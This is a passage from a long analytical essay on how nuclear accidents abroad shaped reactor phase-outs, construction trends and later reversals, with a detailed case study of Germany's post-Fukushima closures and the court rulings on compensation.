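The type of government matters more. Democracies adopted every phase-out in the table. Taiwan and South Korea were both under authoritarian rule in 1986, and neither turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. After becoming democracies, both elected presidents who promised to end it. But India was a democracy throughout and never adopted a phase-out, so free elections seem to make a phase-out possible but not likely.

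Sorge and colleagues add that among countries without nuclear power, those that plan to introduce it tend to be less democratic. One study that Csereklyei summarizes found no common form of government among nuclear states. Both results concern which countries build reactors, not which countries close them.

China's conduct in 2011 is hard to explain by politics alone, since no Chinese party was competing for anti-nuclear votes. Five days after the tsunami, its cabinet stopped approving new plants and ordered inspections of every reactor, including those under construction. Companies continued with the reactors they had begun but started none in 2011, after starting ten in 2010. Approvals resumed in October 2012, but only for coastal sites and for designs that met the latest safety standards. The government seems to have delayed approvals because it wanted to know whether its own plants could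 fail in the same way. The industry's account, unlike the political one, predicts a delay for that reason.

The share of electricity that came from reactors helps explain how fast governments acted. Italy got under 5 percent of its electricity from reactors in 1986, compared with about 70 percent in France, so it could close its plants almost at once without running short of power. Belgium got about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and still chose a phase-out, but its 2003 law let each reactor run for 40 years. Swiss law set no closing dates. A low share alone did not lead to closure. China and India each got less than 5 percent of their electricity from reactors in 2011 and continued to build more.

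Some plants closed because of costs, even though politicians had allowed them to stay open. Between 2015 and 2020, Swedish companies closed their four oldest remaining reactors for business reasons. The Pulaski Foundation's *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2026) names three causes, which are a higher tax on reactor capacity, record-low electricity prices and the cost of safety upgrades needed after Fukushima. The government agreed in 2016 to abolish the tax, but all four reactors still closed.

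The upgrades make it harder to treat cost and the accident as competing explanations for the closures. A Swedish company had to pay for new equipment because of the Fukushima accident, and this expense helped to close reactors that low electricity prices had already made unprofitable. If prices had been higher, the company might have been able to afford the equipment, as the owners of the six reactors still running could.

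### Sweden after two accidents

Sweden allows a better comparison than any pair of countries, because the same parties responded to more than one foreign accident. NTI's *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out* reports that the Centre Party came out against nuclear power in 1973 and left the government over it in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, less than six months before a general election. The government then called a referendum for the following year, which took the question out of the election campaign. Every option on the ballot included an eventual phase-out.

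The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt used this episode to test a standard theory of policy change, the advocacy coalition framework. The theory holds that rival groups have firm beliefs about a policy, and that only an outside shock can bring major change. Nohrstedt (2005) accepted that the shock mattered but found that the parties acted largely out of self-interest, which did not fit the theory. In his revision, a shock is more likely to change policy when a party in power sees it as a threat to its basic interests or a chance to advance them. Those interests include votes, office and party unity.

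Sweden's next steps support him. The government let companies load fuel into new reactors and finish those under construction, and the last two began operating in 1985. A country that had lost confidence in nuclear power would probably not have kept expanding it for five years.

After Chernobyl, Sweden's ruling coalition did not decide to speed up the phase-out, Nohrstedt found in a second study, published in 2008. Chernobyl should have had a much larger effect than Three Mile Island, because it contaminated parts of Sweden, while Three Mile Island had put no radioactivity there. The contamination led workers at the Forsmark plant to raise the first alarm outside the Soviet Union. In 1988 the government announced that closures would begin in 1995, but it withdrew that date in 1991.

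The next election after Chernobyl was more than two years away, which fits Nohrstedt's argument. A simpler explanation is that Sweden already had a plan to leave nuclear power by 2010, so the Social Democrats could answer the public by pointing to it. Two episodes are too few to choose between the two explanations.

Fukushima is the third case, and its immediate effect was again small. In 2010 a centre-right government had partly lifted the ban on new reactors, and the law stayed in force after the accident. According to Holmberg and Hedberg's *The Will of the People?* (2017), new restrictions began in 2014, three years after the accident, when an election brought a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens to power.

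### How long the restrictions lasted

Governments that had restricted nuclear power on their own authority lifted the restrictions soonest. China's pause lasted 19 months, and South Korea's phase-out lasted five years, until the next president dropped it. Restrictions lasted longer where parliaments or voters had decided. France kept its target for eight years and Belgium its phase-out law for 22. Finland took 16 years after Chernobyl to approve another reactor. In Italy, 39 years passed between the first referendum and the law that made nuclear power possible again.

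That law is an incomplete reversal. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies passed it in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86 and the Senate in September by 81 to 51. The government now has 12 months to write the detailed rules. It wants small modular reactors, which companies would assemble largely from factory-built parts. Industry estimates in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) put a single 300-megawatt unit at 3 to 6 billion euros, excluding grid connections. Michele Governatori of the think tank ECCO expects the new rules to show that few private investors are interested. If he is right, cost will keep Italy without reactors even when politics no longer prevents them.

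The Swiss reversal may fail. Parliament backed new plants in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures against the change, Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports, and voters will decide in February.

Governments returning to nuclear power mainly cite secure energy supplies, climate targets and rising demand for electricity. Italy's government cites all three. In Sweden, the energy companies' own association forecasts that demand will grow from 135–140 terawatt-hours a year to as much as 330 in 2045, partly because of the country's climate target for that year. It is hard to know how much these reasons changed anyone's mind, because Sweden, Italy and South Korea all reversed course under right-wing governments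 that had long been friendlier to nuclear power than their opponents and would probably have wanted more of it anyway.

The better evidence comes from parties that once opposed nuclear power. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belgium's government, whose energy minister was a Green, decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years. South Korea's Democratic Party, which had introduced the phase-out, did not restore it after returning to power in 2025. In November 2026, Sweden's Centre Party joined a coalition agreement that promises to keep expanding nuclear power (Tigerstedt 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*).

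Taiwan changed fastest. Its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, stopped in May 2025 under President William Lai of the DPP. By September 2026 the regulator had finished reviewing a plan to restart the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reports that the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) demanded an apology from Lai. However, a KMT president had ruled out longer reactor licences after Fukushima.

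In between, fuel prices had surged. By the end of August, the state utility Taipower had spent over NT$70 billion (about US$2.15 billion) more on natural gas than it would have at prewar prices, according to Liu's *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (2026). Business groups were pressing the government to restart nuclear power. On 28 November, about 62 percent of voters backed an end to the phase-out policy, according to the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

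Energy security is the most convincing of the three reasons, because Belgium and Taiwan both turned back toward nuclear power soon after a fuel shock. Climate policy is less convincing as the trigger, since several of these governments had climate targets for years while they kept their phase-outs. Dependence on imported fuel did not save Italian or Taiwanese reactors after an accident, but it seems to have helped bring governments back to nuclear power later.

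Memories of accidents also fade. In a June 2026 survey that ABC News cites, about 55 percent of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

### What operators lost in the meantime

Those who believe in shared fate can accept most of this and reply that the reversals came too late. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, counts 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl, or about 13 a year, and 194 in the three decades after it, or between six and seven a year. Chernobyl cannot account for the whole decline, since orders had begun to fall in the 1970s and the institute concedes that cheap gas and the opening of electricity markets to competition drew investors away. Even France started building almost no reactors between 1991 and 2007, mainly because it had more than it needed.

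The institute's argument about costs is stronger. It says that frightened voters brought stricter rules and more lawsuits, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build. If so, high costs are one way an accident harms operators abroad, and saying that "costs, not Chernobyl" stopped a plant does not rule out the accident's influence. The Swedish upgrades are a small, well-documented example. But the institute also notes that building costs stayed low in South Korea, where people had watched the same accidents on television. National regulators and builders must account for much of the difference.

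Some companies suffered losses that later changes in the law cannot undo. Italy's old plants will not run again. Belgium had already shut three of its seven reactors for good when it repealed its phase-out, and two more closed before the end of that year. Sweden closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005 under the policy that followed Three Mile Island, and a company has now applied for state aid to build two large reactors on the same site. Barsebäck's owner received compensation, so its case gives only limited support to the claim that innocent operators suffer for other people's accidents.

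The long break has also made investors wary of the next government. Sweden has not started a new reactor for more than 40 years, and the state is taking a 60 percent stake in the company that plans to build three at Ringhals. According to the Pulaski Foundation, the state is also offering loans, a guaranteed price for the electricity and compensation for companies whose projects are harmed by a change in energy policy.

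## Whether the accidents caused the fall in reactor building abroad

By the Tony Blair Institute's count, reactors opened about half as fast after Chernobyl as before it. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much the accidents contributed to such falls. They agree that Chernobyl reduced building but disagree about Three Mile Island. None of them could cleanly separate the effect of an accident from the effects of nuclear power's other problems in the same years.

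### Construction starts

Csereklyei studied construction starts, the formal beginning of work on a new reactor, in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. A start is closer to the decision to build than a plant's opening is. She estimated how much less capacity, in megawatts, countries began building each year after an accident at Lucens (Switzerland, 1969), Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. She allowed for each country's energy consumption, its starts in the previous year and fixed differences between countries.

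Csereklyei found a negative worldwide effect only for Chernobyl. Its coefficient was −0.82, or −0.54 when she allowed for a steady downward trend. The coefficients for Three Mile Island were −0.02 and −0.15, and neither differed clearly from zero, although construction starts in the United States fell heavily. In the published version of her working paper, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), she concluded that Chernobyl's effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. In the working paper, the effect ended in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea, but was still present in 2009 in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa.

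She chose those end dates by running 30,504 regressions for every country, one for each combination of how long the three accidents' effects might have lasted, and keeping the combination that fitted the data best. She then used the chosen periods to estimate the worldwide effect. This allows an accident's effect to last longer in some countries than in others, but because she picked the periods to fit the same data she used to estimate the effect, the results look more certain than they are.

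Some of the country results are also hard to believe, as Csereklyei admits. The accident at Lucens, which few people outside Switzerland remember, appears to have held back building in China and Russia. Finland's long gap in building counts as an effect of Three Mile Island, although Finland shelved its fifth reactor after Chernobyl. France counts as one of the countries worst hit by Chernobyl, but she suspects it had already built enough reactors.

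Csereklyei's 2014 conference slides repeat the worldwide estimates with more cautious margins of error. If Chernobyl had no effect, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be 0.01 for the −0.82 and 0.06 for the −0.54, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The −0.54 is the fairer estimate because it allows for a decline that was already under way, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

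### Turning the coefficients into percentages

Csereklyei measured starts as a natural logarithm, so an effect of −0.82 is a fall of 56 percent (e^−0.82 = 0.44). The smaller coefficient, −0.54, is a fall of 42 percent (e^−0.54 = 0.58). The larger estimate implies that without Chernobyl there would have been 127 percent more new capacity (e^0.82 = 2.27), not the 82 percent she reported, because a coefficient can be read directly as a percentage only when it is small.

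Even the corrected percentages are rough, because in most years most countries start no reactor. The median capacity started in her data is zero, the average is 318 megawatts and the maximum is over 23,000. Zero has no logarithm, so she added one megawatt to every figure before taking logs. The value for a year without a start is then ln 1, or 0, and the value for a year with one 1,000-megawatt reactor is ln 1,001, or 6.9. A second reactor of that size in the same year adds only 0.7. The coefficient therefore depends mostly on whether a country started any reactor that year.

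Suppose that Chernobyl's only effect was to stop some 1,000-megawatt reactors that countries would otherwise have started. An average drop of 0.82 then means that this happened in 0.82 ÷ 6.9, or about 12 percent, of the affected years. Someone could record exactly the same events in other units, adding one kilowatt or one gigawatt instead:

| Unit added before taking logs | Score of one 1,000 MW start | Resulting coefficient | Apparent fall |
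|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 13.8 | −1.64 | 81% |
| 1 megawatt | 6.9 | −0.82 | 56% |
| 1 gigawatt | 0.69 | −0.08 | 8% |

The same history gives a fall of 8 percent or 81 percent, depending on the unit, so counting lost starts is safer. On the same assumption, an affected country lost about one start every eight years by the larger estimate and one every thirteen by the smaller. If all 31 countries were affected at once, they would have lost between two and four reactors a year in total, compared with a fall of six or seven a year in the Tony Blair Institute's count of openings. This rough calculation suggests that the accidents explain a meaningful part of the decline, but well short of all of it.

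### The falls of 72 and 90 percent

Some published figures are much larger. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide and says countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. It attributes the 72 percent figure only to "statistical analysis".

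Both probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, judging by his subject and method, although the commentary does not name him. *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann 2011) describes a database covering every nuclear power plant built worldwide between 1965 and 2000, and nearly 75 accidents. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012), a journal article using data for 129 countries over the same years, found that major accidents make reactor construction substantially less likely, especially in democracies and in countries that have not invested in nuclear power before. According to Csereklyei, the effect was significant for both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

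If the percentages are his, they describe a fall in the chance that a country starts building a reactor, so it is wrong to call them "a decline in reactor construction". That chance is small to begin with. If 5 countries in 100 would have started a reactor in a given year, a 90 percent fall leaves 1 in 200. The number of reactors built could fall by much less, for instance if most of the countries that gave up would have built only one plant.

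Fuhrmann and Csereklyei probably disagree about Three Mile Island because they set up the comparison differently. He included nearly a hundred countries that she left out, most of which have never had a reactor, and he looked at whether a country built reactors rather than how much it built. Csereklyei also criticised earlier studies for assuming that an accident's effect lasts equally long everywhere or continues to the end of the data. Under that assumption, anything else that discouraged building between 1979 and 2000 could be mistaken for an effect of Three Mile Island.

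Her finding of no worldwide effect also has a weakness, since she left out plants that companies abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island. But most of these plants were in the United States, where she already finds a large effect. For operators in other countries, her result is the more convincing of the two.

### Reactors in operation

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a draft marked "preliminary", compares how fast the number of running reactors grew in each of 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. The table gives the change in yearly growth, in reactors per country.

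| Countries | No further controls | Allowing for income | Allowing for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, or about 20 each. They had added about 0.65 reactors per country per year over roughly 30 years, so a fall of 0.70 means their growth stopped completely.

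The growth did stop, but the timing is weak evidence of the cause. A reactor usually takes about a decade to get from order to operation, so the number running in the late 1980s mostly reflects decisions from the 1970s. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post about the draft on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, overlooks this delay when it states that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. No American company started a new reactor for about 30 years after Three Mile Island, as Csereklyei notes, and that accident happened seven years before Chernobyl. The American total kept rising into the 1980s because companies were finishing plants they had begun earlier, and it levelled off when those plants were done.

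The number of operating reactors worldwide shows the same delay, with growth slowing sharply only around 1990. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* gives 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019. The total was 363 in 1985, so it grew by about 14 a year from 1985 to 1989, roughly as fast as before Chernobyl, and by less than one a year over the next three decades. The two sources may count slightly differently, but the slowdown is too large for that to matter.

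*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the research, offers an answer to this objection by attributing the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays affect half-built reactors immediately, so Chernobyl could have reduced the number that opened soon afterwards. It probably did delay some plants. But delays were a problem before 1986, and Three Mile Island had made them worse in the United States by bringing stricter licensing and local resistance.

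The comparison between democracies and other countries is the closest the draft comes to having a control group, but the two groups differed in other ways that weaken the comparison. The democracies were richer, had far more reactors and had been adding them much faster, so their rate of building had more room to fall, whatever the cause. Many also relied on private companies to finance plants, which made them more sensitive to costs than a state that could order its own utility to build.

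### Who used the accident

Makarin and colleagues think that democracies slowed reactor building partly because competitors of nuclear power took advantage of public fear. They matched fossil fuel companies' campaign donations with votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014, and compared how each politician voted when receiving more or less of this money. Before Chernobyl, politicians did not cast fewer pro-nuclear votes when they received more money. Afterwards they did, and the link was concentrated in close votes, where between 40 and 60 percent voted yes.

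They also compared fossil fuel companies' donations with those of other firms. By their estimate, the fossil fuel companies gave 40 percent more in the 1986 election cycle than the comparison predicted, about 49 percent more over the following decade and 145 percent more in the two cycles after Fukushima. These percentages have the same flaw as those for construction starts, because the economists added 1 before taking logs and firms gave nothing in about four fifths of cases. Among companies that did donate, the amounts did not clearly rise until after Fukushima. The firmer result for 1986 is that a fossil fuel company became about four percentage points more likely to donate at all.

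Oil prices collapsed in the same year, which gave oil companies many other reasons to seek influence in Congress. Donors may also have favoured politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Congress as a whole did not turn against it. On average, members voted the pro-nuclear way 35 percent of the time before Chernobyl and 40 percent afterwards. The anti-nuclear share also rose, from 53 to 56 percent, because fewer members were absent. The comparison is rough because the bills differed between the two periods, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbyists had captured nuclear policy.

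The newspaper evidence is more suggestive. Papers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it, although fossil fuel companies did not increase their advertising. Editors may have wanted to please important advertisers without being asked. The papers may also have served regions where many readers worked in oil or coal and already disliked nuclear power.

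In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs. Before Chernobyl, these MPs gave about as many anti-nuclear speeches as other MPs. Afterwards, each gave roughly one extra speech every eight months, a large increase given that the average MP gave one every four years. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for safety is unlikely to explain the increase.

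The threat to coal jobs is a more likely explanation. The miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. Britain had 133 coal mines at the end of 1985 and 65 in 1990. These MPs were already defending coal jobs, and Chernobyl gave them a better argument. The extra speeches began in 1987, when an election was approaching and mines were closing, rather than in the weeks after the accident.

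Nuclear power's rivals probably did not stop many reactors by trying to profit from a foreign accident. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and Csereklyei found that British construction starts were higher than expected from 1986 to 1988. The research by Makarin and colleagues is good evidence that rivals made such attempts, but much weaker evidence that these attempts explain the fall in building.

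### The estimate of lives shortened by air pollution

Building fewer reactors can lead to more air pollution from coal. Makarin and colleagues used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to measure particles in the air over the city nearest to each nuclear plant, before and after the plant opened. They converted the improvement in air quality into life expectancy and estimated that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. To estimate how many plants Chernobyl had prevented, they multiplied the fall of 0.301 reactors a year per country by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 plants. They concluded that about 318 million years of life were lost, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

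They warn against taking the total literally, mainly because their pollution data begin long after the accident. The figure of 389 reactors is a bigger problem, because it implies that without Chernobyl the world would have built more additional reactors than it had in 1985. Of these, 173 would have been in the United States, where companies had stopped starting new ones years before the accident. The total also multiplies the 389 reactors by 816,000 life years, which is the benefit of opening a plant. Many plants have several reactors, so the total is too large even if Chernobyl prevented all 389.

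Where fear of an accident kept coal plants running, people died from the pollution, and researchers have found higher air pollution after Germany's later reactor closures too. The slowdown in construction may also have made nuclear power less safe. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to those elsewhere, because companies kept running old reactors instead of replacing them. Makarin and colleagues estimate that older reactors have more accidents.

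### The case that costs had already stopped construction

Csereklyei and Sorge and colleagues both note that reactor building had already been declining since the mid-1970s. Hultman and Koomey found that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. They accept that fear of accidents turned the public against new plants, but say the industry already faced large economic obstacles.

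According to Csereklyei, demand for large power stations that run around the clock grew by 6 to 7 percent a year in the 1960s but began to shrink after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Inflation and interest rates rose, which especially hurts nuclear plants because their owners borrow most of the money years before selling any electricity. American companies also ordered many different designs, each needing its own licence. Some plants cost ten times their budgets.

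Saudi Arabia roughly tripled its oil production from 1985, and prices collapsed. Cheaper oil weakened one of the main reasons for building reactors at almost the same time as the Chernobyl accident. Neither the 2013 regressions on construction starts nor the comparison of operating reactors includes fuel prices, so what looks like an effect of Chernobyl in either could be an effect of cheap oil. A few years later the Soviet bloc's economies collapsed, and their energy consumption fell too. Csereklyei takes energy consumption into account, though her figures for Russia and Ukraine begin only in 1985.

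The evidence that costs caused the fall is also incomplete. When she added interest rates and inflation to her regressions, neither had a clear effect on starts, and Chernobyl's coefficient hardly changed. Few countries had complete figures for both, so this is a weak test, but people who blame the cost of borrowing have no better test. Accidents can also raise costs, as the Tony Blair Institute argues. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, written for the accident's thirtieth anniversary, sensibly treats the accident as one factor among several.

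More years of data will not settle this, because a variable that starts in 1986 for every country also captures the effects of anything else that changed that year. A stronger test would compare countries that the accident affected to different degrees. Csereklyei checked whether the accident's effect lasted longer in countries whose capitals were closer to Chernobyl, and found no pattern. But distance is a crude measure, because wind and rain carried heavy fallout to parts of Norway and Wales while sparing some closer places. None of these studies compared countries by how much fallout they received or how closely their reactors resembled Chernobyl's.

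Public opinion gives some reason to think that Chernobyl did damage. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power dropped from 35 to 22 percent right after the accident, and the negative share rose from 32 to 44 percent. A slow rise in construction costs would not explain such a change within a few weeks. Together with the construction data, this makes it likely that Chernobyl deepened a slump that had begun about ten years earlier and helped to prolong it, mostly in democracies. The size of the effect is unknown, and the percentage estimates in circulation are too uncertain to use.

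### Construction after Fukushima

These studies cannot show how Fukushima affected reactor building. The data in Fuhrmann's article end in 2000 and Csereklyei's in 2009, while Makarin and colleagues treat everything after Chernobyl as a single period. A few weeks after Fukushima, Fuhrmann wrote that it might be premature to expect a large fall in nuclear development worldwide, but in the 2012 article he thought a true "nuclear energy renaissance" unlikely.

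Raw counts of reactors do not show a collapse in construction. In 2020, the German economic research institute DIW reported that 46 reactors were under construction, though it added that Western market economies had more or less stopped building them. By 2026, about 70 were under construction and more than 400 were running in 31 countries, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. The clearest effect on construction outside Japan was China's brief halt to new starts in 2011.

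In the United States, support for nuclear power fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, according to Gallup polls that Makarin and colleagues cite. Companies still went ahead with the country's first new reactors in decades. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned their reactors in 2017 because of delays and overspending. The estimated cost of two more in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and their builders continued only with federal help. By comparison, recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each.

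Csereklyei predicted in 2014 that building would continue where governments backed it and energy demand was growing, and would suffer most where nuclear power had to compete in a free market. That is roughly what happened, but high construction costs would have produced the same pattern without the Fukushima accident.

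## Germany's closure of its reactors after Fukushima

Germany had 17 reactors when the tsunami struck Fukushima. Eight lost their operating licences within five months, and the other nine had closed by April 2023. E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, ran the reactors. None of the four companies was involved in the accident, and a safety review in the spring of 2011 found their plants better protected than TEPCO's. Germany had already decided once, years before the accident, to give up nuclear power, so Fukushima may not have caused the closures. If it did, Germany is the clearest case of a nuclear accident in one country harming operators in another.

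### The first phase-out and its reversal

A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on the first phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and put it into law in 2002. The law gave each plant a remaining allowance of electricity to generate, and the plant had to close once it was used up. Companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. The law set no final date, but at normal output the last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

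After the 2009 election, Angela Merkel formed a government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, which wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". Its law of 8 December 2010 increased the allowances by an average of 12 years' output per plant. E.ON said it then invested several hundred million euros to run its plants for longer (Flux Energie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*).

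On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down during this moratorium, and an eighth, Krümmel, was already idle. The Local reported that Merkel told parliament, "When in doubt, opt for safety." World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) calls the reaction "extreme" and criticizes the government for ordering the shutdown without first seeking independent regulatory advice.

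### What the safety review found

The environment ministry sought advice afterwards, on 17 March, when it asked the Reactor Safety Commission, its independent panel of nuclear experts, to examine all 17 reactors. The panel reported two months later. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarises the results.

The panel considered a tsunami like Japan's practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima Daiichi could not withstand a tsunami of a size expected about once in 1,000 years. German plants were designed for earthquakes expected about once in 10,000 years and floods expected about once in 100,000 years. Every German plant also had at least one more assured power supply than Fukushima Daiichi and more emergency generators, including at least two shielded against outside impacts.

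The experts then asked how the plants would cope with events worse than their designers had assumed, such as a long power failure or an aircraft crash. The panel's chairman, Rudolf Wieland, told reporters that no plant earned the highest grade on every criterion, according to The Local. Older plants did not always do worse, because their owners had fitted some of them with extra emergency systems. That was awkward for a government that had just shut down reactors by age. UBA's *RSK publishes safety review report* notes that the report made no specific recommendation on whether the seven oldest should close for good.

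The panel had only two months for the review. It admitted that it had to assume most of its grading criteria because it could not derive them from proper calculations, and it often asked for further analysis. The review therefore did not prove that the plants were safe, but it did establish that they did not share Fukushima's particular weaknesses. This left the government without a technical reason to treat the Japanese accident as a warning about German equipment.

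### Why the government closed them all the same

Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission of 17 members, including scientists, a cardinal, a Protestant bishop and a trade union leader. In its report of 30 May, *Germany's energy transition* (Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, 2011), the commission conceded that the risks of nuclear energy "have not changed since Fukushima" but said that people now saw them differently. It gave three reasons: the accident had happened in a high-tech country; weeks later, nobody could say when it would end or how much damage it would do; and the wave had exceeded what the designers had planned for, which cast doubt on every safety calculation that depends on such assumptions.

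The members disagreed about how to judge a risk like this. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. They argued that the worst accident has no clear limit in space or time, so nobody can weigh it against the benefits. They also argued that multiplying the damage by a tiny probability makes an unacceptable risk look acceptable. Others wanted to compare the damage and probability of accidents for nuclear power and its alternatives, and accepted that the comparison could favour nuclear power in one country and count against it in another.

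Both groups could support closing the plants because both believed that Germany had less dangerous ways to make electricity. The commission recommended an exit within ten years. It wanted the eight reactors already shut down to stay closed, since the country was managing without their 8.5 gigawatts. For the members who compared risks, the case for closure depended on what would replace the reactors, and the commission warned against simply burning more fossil fuel or importing nuclear power from neighbouring countries.

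In her 9 June speech to parliament, *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*, Merkel (2011) said everyone knew that the same earthquake and tsunami would not happen in Germany. She had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that such an accident would not occur in practice in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards. After it occurred in Japan, she no longer trusted the experts' estimates of probability, on which politicians had to base their decisions.

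If Japanese engineers had misjudged the worst case, German engineers could have misjudged a different one. This argument is better than fear of a tsunami because it applies to any reactor in any country. But it does not explain the timetable, since a government that distrusted all estimates of the worst case would hardly have let nine reactors run for up to 11 more years. Merkel was also weighing the risk of power cuts, and her plan allowed the grid regulator to keep one of the closed reactors in reserve until the spring of 2013.

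Parliament passed the law by a large majority on 30 June, and it took effect on 6 August. The law cancelled the 2010 extension, ended the licences of the eight idle reactors and for the first time set a closing date for each of the others. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, one reactor closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more in 2021. The last three, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government let them run until mid-April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

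### What the companies lost

The biggest loss was the extra operating time. A 1,300-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time generates about 10 terawatt-hours a year. At €50 per megawatt-hour, roughly the German wholesale price in 2011, that output would earn about €500 million a year, or €6 billion over 12 years, before fuel, wages and taxes. Electricity prices fell sharply over the next five years, so the loss was probably smaller at first than the companies had feared.

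Vattenfall suffered most relative to its size, because both of the plants it ran, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, were among the eight that closed at once. It still held allowances from 2002 but had no running plant of its own where it could use them. RWE had the same problem with part of its allowances, while E.ON and EnBW had enough newer reactors to use up theirs. Vattenfall's reputation also suffered. At a race it sponsored in Berlin that spring, many runners carried anti-nuclear flags, according to *German energy*, a 2011 press article.

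The companies also paid a tax on nuclear fuel from 2011 to 2016. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in 2017 because the state may not invent new kinds of tax at will, as Energy and Climate Law's *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017) explains. The companies got back more than €6 billion, far more than they later received for the phase-out. But the tax predated Fukushima, so the refund did not compensate them for losses caused by the accident.

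### Biblis and the limits of an emergency order

RWE went to court over the moratorium. The state of Hesse had ordered it to shut down the two reactors at Biblis, under a provision of nuclear law meant for plants that pose a danger. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because Hesse had not given RWE a hearing first and had not shown that the legal conditions for a shutdown existed. That December the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. RWE then demanded damages of about €235 million. E.ON and EnBW, which had obeyed similar orders without contesting them, also sued for damages, but regional courts rejected both claims in 2016.

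German regulators therefore needed evidence about a plant itself before they could close it, and an accident at another plant abroad was not enough. An operator that had not had an accident would want this protection. The next question was whether parliament also needed such evidence to close plants.

### Which losses the Constitutional Court protected

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law before the Constitutional Court. EnBW, mostly owned by German public bodies, did not. A state-owned company normally cannot claim constitutional rights against the state, but the judges made an exception for Vattenfall because it had no influence within the German state and no other effective remedy in Germany.

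In its judgment of 6 December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. It did not treat the closures as expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing from the companies. But even a lawful limit on property must be fair. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the judges separated the losses in this way:

| Loss | Did the state have to make up for it? | The court's reason |
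|---|---|---|
| The extra years granted in 2010 | No | They were a recent political concession, which the companies had not earned and had barely begun to rely on |
| Allowances from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could not use in their own plants | Yes, with money, longer operation or some other settlement | They had compensated the companies for the first phase-out, and competitors could use theirs in full |
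| Investments made because of the extension, between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011 | Yes, in some form | Parliament had itself encouraged the companies to invest |

The companies therefore received no compensation for their largest loss. The court used the 2002 bargain as its baseline and protected the companies from being left worse off than they would have been under its terms.

The judges also found nothing wrong with parliament's reaction to Fukushima, although the accident had brought "no new finding as to dangers" in Germany. They held that lawmakers may give weight to an event that only makes people more aware of a risk when a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance. They declined to say how far public fear could justify such measures in general, but their ruling meant that parliament could close sound nuclear plants because of an accident abroad, provided it honoured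 its earlier promises.

Some observers thought the companies had won very little. Clean Energy Wire (2016) quoted one assessment that their "billion-euro demands are done for", which proved too pessimistic.

### The arbitration claim and the settlement

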